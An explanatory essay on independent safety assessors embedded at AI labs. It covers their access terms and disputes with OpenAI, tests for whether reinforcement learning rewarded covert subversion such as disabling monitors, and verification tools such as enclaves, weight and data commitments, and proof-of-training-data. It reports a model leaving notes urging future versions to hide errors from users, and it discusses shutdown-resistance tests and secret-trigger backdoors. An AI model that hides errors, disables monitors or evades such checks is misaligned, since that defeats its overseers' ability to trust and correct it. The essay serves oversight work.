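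These arrangements combine parts of different access levels. Apollo and METR get training records that belong to full-run access, but the announced terms describe querying checkpoints, not reading or changing their activations. They can therefore study how behavior changed during training, but have no clear way to test which feature or circuit produced the behavior. Goodfire is the only assessor whose terms mention internals, and it will report mainly to OpenAI's staff.

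The publication terms are better than those of 2025. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

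### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics immediately compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo can discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the program a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

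OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The argument resumed in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still going on. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Chen said the assessors had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

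The critics are right about the September pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has also fallen short of the November agreement, because neither Meinke nor Chen publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

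Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators first but had made less visible progress. It announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, but it had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over publication, although Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

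### Testing whether training rewarded subversion

One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not incentivize subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions. The concern has some basis, as UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

The easiest test uses the reward records. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at one task and make the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and disables a monitor in two of the attempts. Those two receive rewards of 0.9 each and the other six receive 0.5 each, so the average is 0.6. Training will make the two subversive attempts more likely because their rewards are above average. Apollo could repeat this comparison for every task in which some attempts were subversive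 and others were not.

This test can miss subversion that Apollo doesn't recognize, especially if it doesn't appear in the written reasoning. It can also miss indirect incentives. For example, rewarding a model for cheating on coding tests might make it more deceptive elsewhere, even if no attempt in the records was itself subversive.

To look for such effects, Apollo would need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, several from during it and the final one. It could test them all on the same new scenarios and see whether subversion became more common. Rare behavior would require many trials, about 2,300 per checkpoint for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 percent rate and a 2 percent rate at the usual significance level. A rise might also reflect greater skill at finding and disabling monitors. Apollo could check this by asking each checkpoint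 to find and change similar settings for a permitted purpose.

A low rate means little if the model trained on similar tests. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who says that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. Apollo would therefore have to search the training data for scenarios like those in its own tests.

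Testing whether the rewards caused the change requires retraining, but only from the last checkpoint before subversion increased. Apollo could train two branches from there, one with the original rewards and one that gives subversive attempts no credit. If only the first became more subversive, and this held across several seeds, the rewards would be the likely cause. If the increase took 5 percent of the original run, four seeds for each branch would use about 40 percent as much compute as that run. UA.News's list of Apollo's access doesn't include rerunning training. OpenAI promises the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", but it's unclear whether that would cover eight partial runs of a leading model.

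All these tests cover only the run that Apollo can examine. The incentive might have come from another stage, or from an earlier model whose answers went into the fine-tuning data, as happened with the goblins. If Apollo sees only one reinforcement learning run, it can conclude at most that this run did not noticeably reward the kinds of subversion Apollo looked for. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

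### What the assessor knows and what readers can check

Redacting a report affects only its readers, because an assessor who has seen a training record still knows what it contained after OpenAI removes it from the report. Restricting access weakens the evidence for everyone, including the assessor.

Suppose Apollo's evidence is 20 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, Apollo should be about 95 percent confident in the claim. A reader who sees only the conclusion has to estimate how often Apollo would endorse true and false claims. If the reader thinks Apollo would endorse 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, the endorsement is only 4 times as likely if the claim is true, and the reader should be 80 percent confident. Publishing the method and data would let the reader assess the evidence directly, but the reader still couldn't repeat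 the test without access to the model.

An assessor might also have reasons to hold back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They also said that OpenAI's redactions and feedback removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

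Under its terms, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee adds a second informed reader, though it isn't independent of OpenAI. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined, so readers can at least judge how selective the evidence was.

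### Examining a model without receiving it

The National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts open models, shows how outsiders could experiment on a closed model's activations without holding its weights. A researcher uses a programming library, NNsight, to write instructions such as "run the French prompt, copy the output of this attention head into the Italian prompt, and return the logits of 'Paris' and 'Rome'." The library sends the instructions to a server that holds the model, which runs them and returns the two logits.

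A developer could offer the same service for a closed model but would have to limit what it returns. Many steps inside a transformer multiply a vector x by a fixed matrix W to give y = Wx. Someone who collects x and y for as many independent inputs as x has entries can arrange them as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and recover the weights exactly:

W = Y X⁻¹

For a width of 4,096, that takes only 4,096 pairs of vectors. A safer interface would return summaries, such as the effect of a patch or the accuracy of a probe, and limit how many raw activations it releases. This would still allow most of the causal tests described earlier, but new sparse autoencoders would have to be trained on the developer's machines.

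If assessors submit finished tests for the developer's staff to run, they depend on the staff to use the right model and return all the results. They also have to wait for the staff each time they want to follow up an unexpected result. On-site work, as in OpenAI's pilots, avoids some of this delay.

A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, reduces the need to trust the staff. It keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The developer loads the model and the assessor loads secret test prompts, and neither sees the other's material. Before sending anything, the assessor asks for *remote attestation*, a statement signed by the processor that identifies the software it is running.

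Attestation also has weaknesses. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user has verified a genuine enclave. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). An assessor whose connection was redirected might send secret prompts to the compromised machine. Enclaves also require trust in the company that made the processor.

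### Checking which model and which data

The model an assessor examines may differ from the one the public uses. A *cryptographic commitment* partly addresses this problem. The developer runs the weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even one weight would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string. The assessor hashes the file under examination and compares the result with the published string.

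A match shows that the assessor has the file the developer committed to, but not that the public service runs it. Outsiders could test this by saving replies from the service and having the assessor send the same prompts to the committed model. If replies were deterministic and a substituted model answered 1 percent of prompts differently, 300 random prompts would detect the substitution 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real services add system prompts and randomness, and may run a compressed copy of the weights, so the assessor would also need to know those settings. A model altered to respond differently only to a secret trigger would almost certainly pass this test.

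Developers can commit to training data in a similar way. They hash each document in a list, then hash the results in pairs until one string remains. To prove that a document was on the list, a developer reveals it along with one hash for each round of pairing. A list of 3.2 billion documents, the number that OLMoTrace searches, requires 32 hashes. If the list is sorted, the developer can also prove that a document is missing by revealing the two neighboring documents it would have fallen between.

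The commitment prevents later changes to the list, but a developer could commit to a false list from the start. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) by defining a proof-of-training-data, a procedure that convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. The developer hands over the ordered data, code and checkpoints, and fixes the random seed by a method that stops the developer from choosing a convenient one. The verifier then reruns parts of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints.

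Replaying a sample catches large frauds more reliably than small ones. If a run has 100 segments and the developer falsified 30, replaying 10 at random will include at least one false segment 98 percent of the time. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 10 percent. Replaying a tenth of the Olmo 3 Think 32B run would cost roughly $275,000.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud also use a test based on memory, which takes less computation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect then fades. If the log lists a batch just before a checkpoint but the checkpoint doesn't predict that batch unusually well, the developer probably didn't use it at that point. The test works well against a log full of invented data, but it may miss a small amount of real data that the developer left out, such as a few documents that plant a backdoor. The verifier also needs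 the weights and the data, which developers most want to protect. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates much of its own training text, so the log would have to include every attempt and reward.

Incomplete records are a problem even without fraud. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A commitment made before the investigation would have given them a list to check the transcripts against.

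### What laws can compel

The embedded assessments are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

The European Union has stronger powers. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording could cover experiments on activations, but it doesn't mention checkpoints or retraining, and a developer might contest such a request. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the public may be unable to check an evaluation that convinces the Commission.

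State law in the United States has mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report how much they involved third-party evaluators, but it doesn't entitle those evaluators to weights or training data. A law that requires an audit would have to specify what the auditor can see, or a developer could comply by giving the auditor only documents and text-only access to the model.

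Lawsuits can compel more disclosure in a particular case. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and others, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A court could order OpenAI to produce relevant training records, though probably under confidentiality rules like those in the authors' copyright case.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

The security objection is strongest against giving outsiders copies of the weights. EconoTimes, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers, and each extra copy would give them another target. The objection is much weaker against experiments that run on the developer's machines and return only summaries.

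Companies also fear that embedded evaluators will take proprietary information to competitors. Reuters reports that measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Having employees watch evaluators could discourage the employees from speaking openly. Barring evaluators from working at two laboratories would help protect trade secrets, but it would also reduce the already small number of qualified people available to each laboratory.

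Some tests would expose more of a developer's secrets than others, depending on the claim. Testing whether a direction represents deception requires activations and interventions but reveals little about how to build a competing model. Testing claims about training requires the data, rewards and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Reuters' source on past dealings with the laboratories says that, to judge risk, evaluators may need information that companies consider crucial. Developers therefore have the strongest case for secrecy on the claims that outsiders have the fewest other ways to test.

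Cost is a serious objection to retraining leading models, but not to most other tests. A probe or patching experiment uses much less computing power than a training run, and a company that already serves the public can afford to query several checkpoints. Staff time may be the larger expense. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or missed key details. More people and longer visits would probably have improved that investigation more than additional processors.
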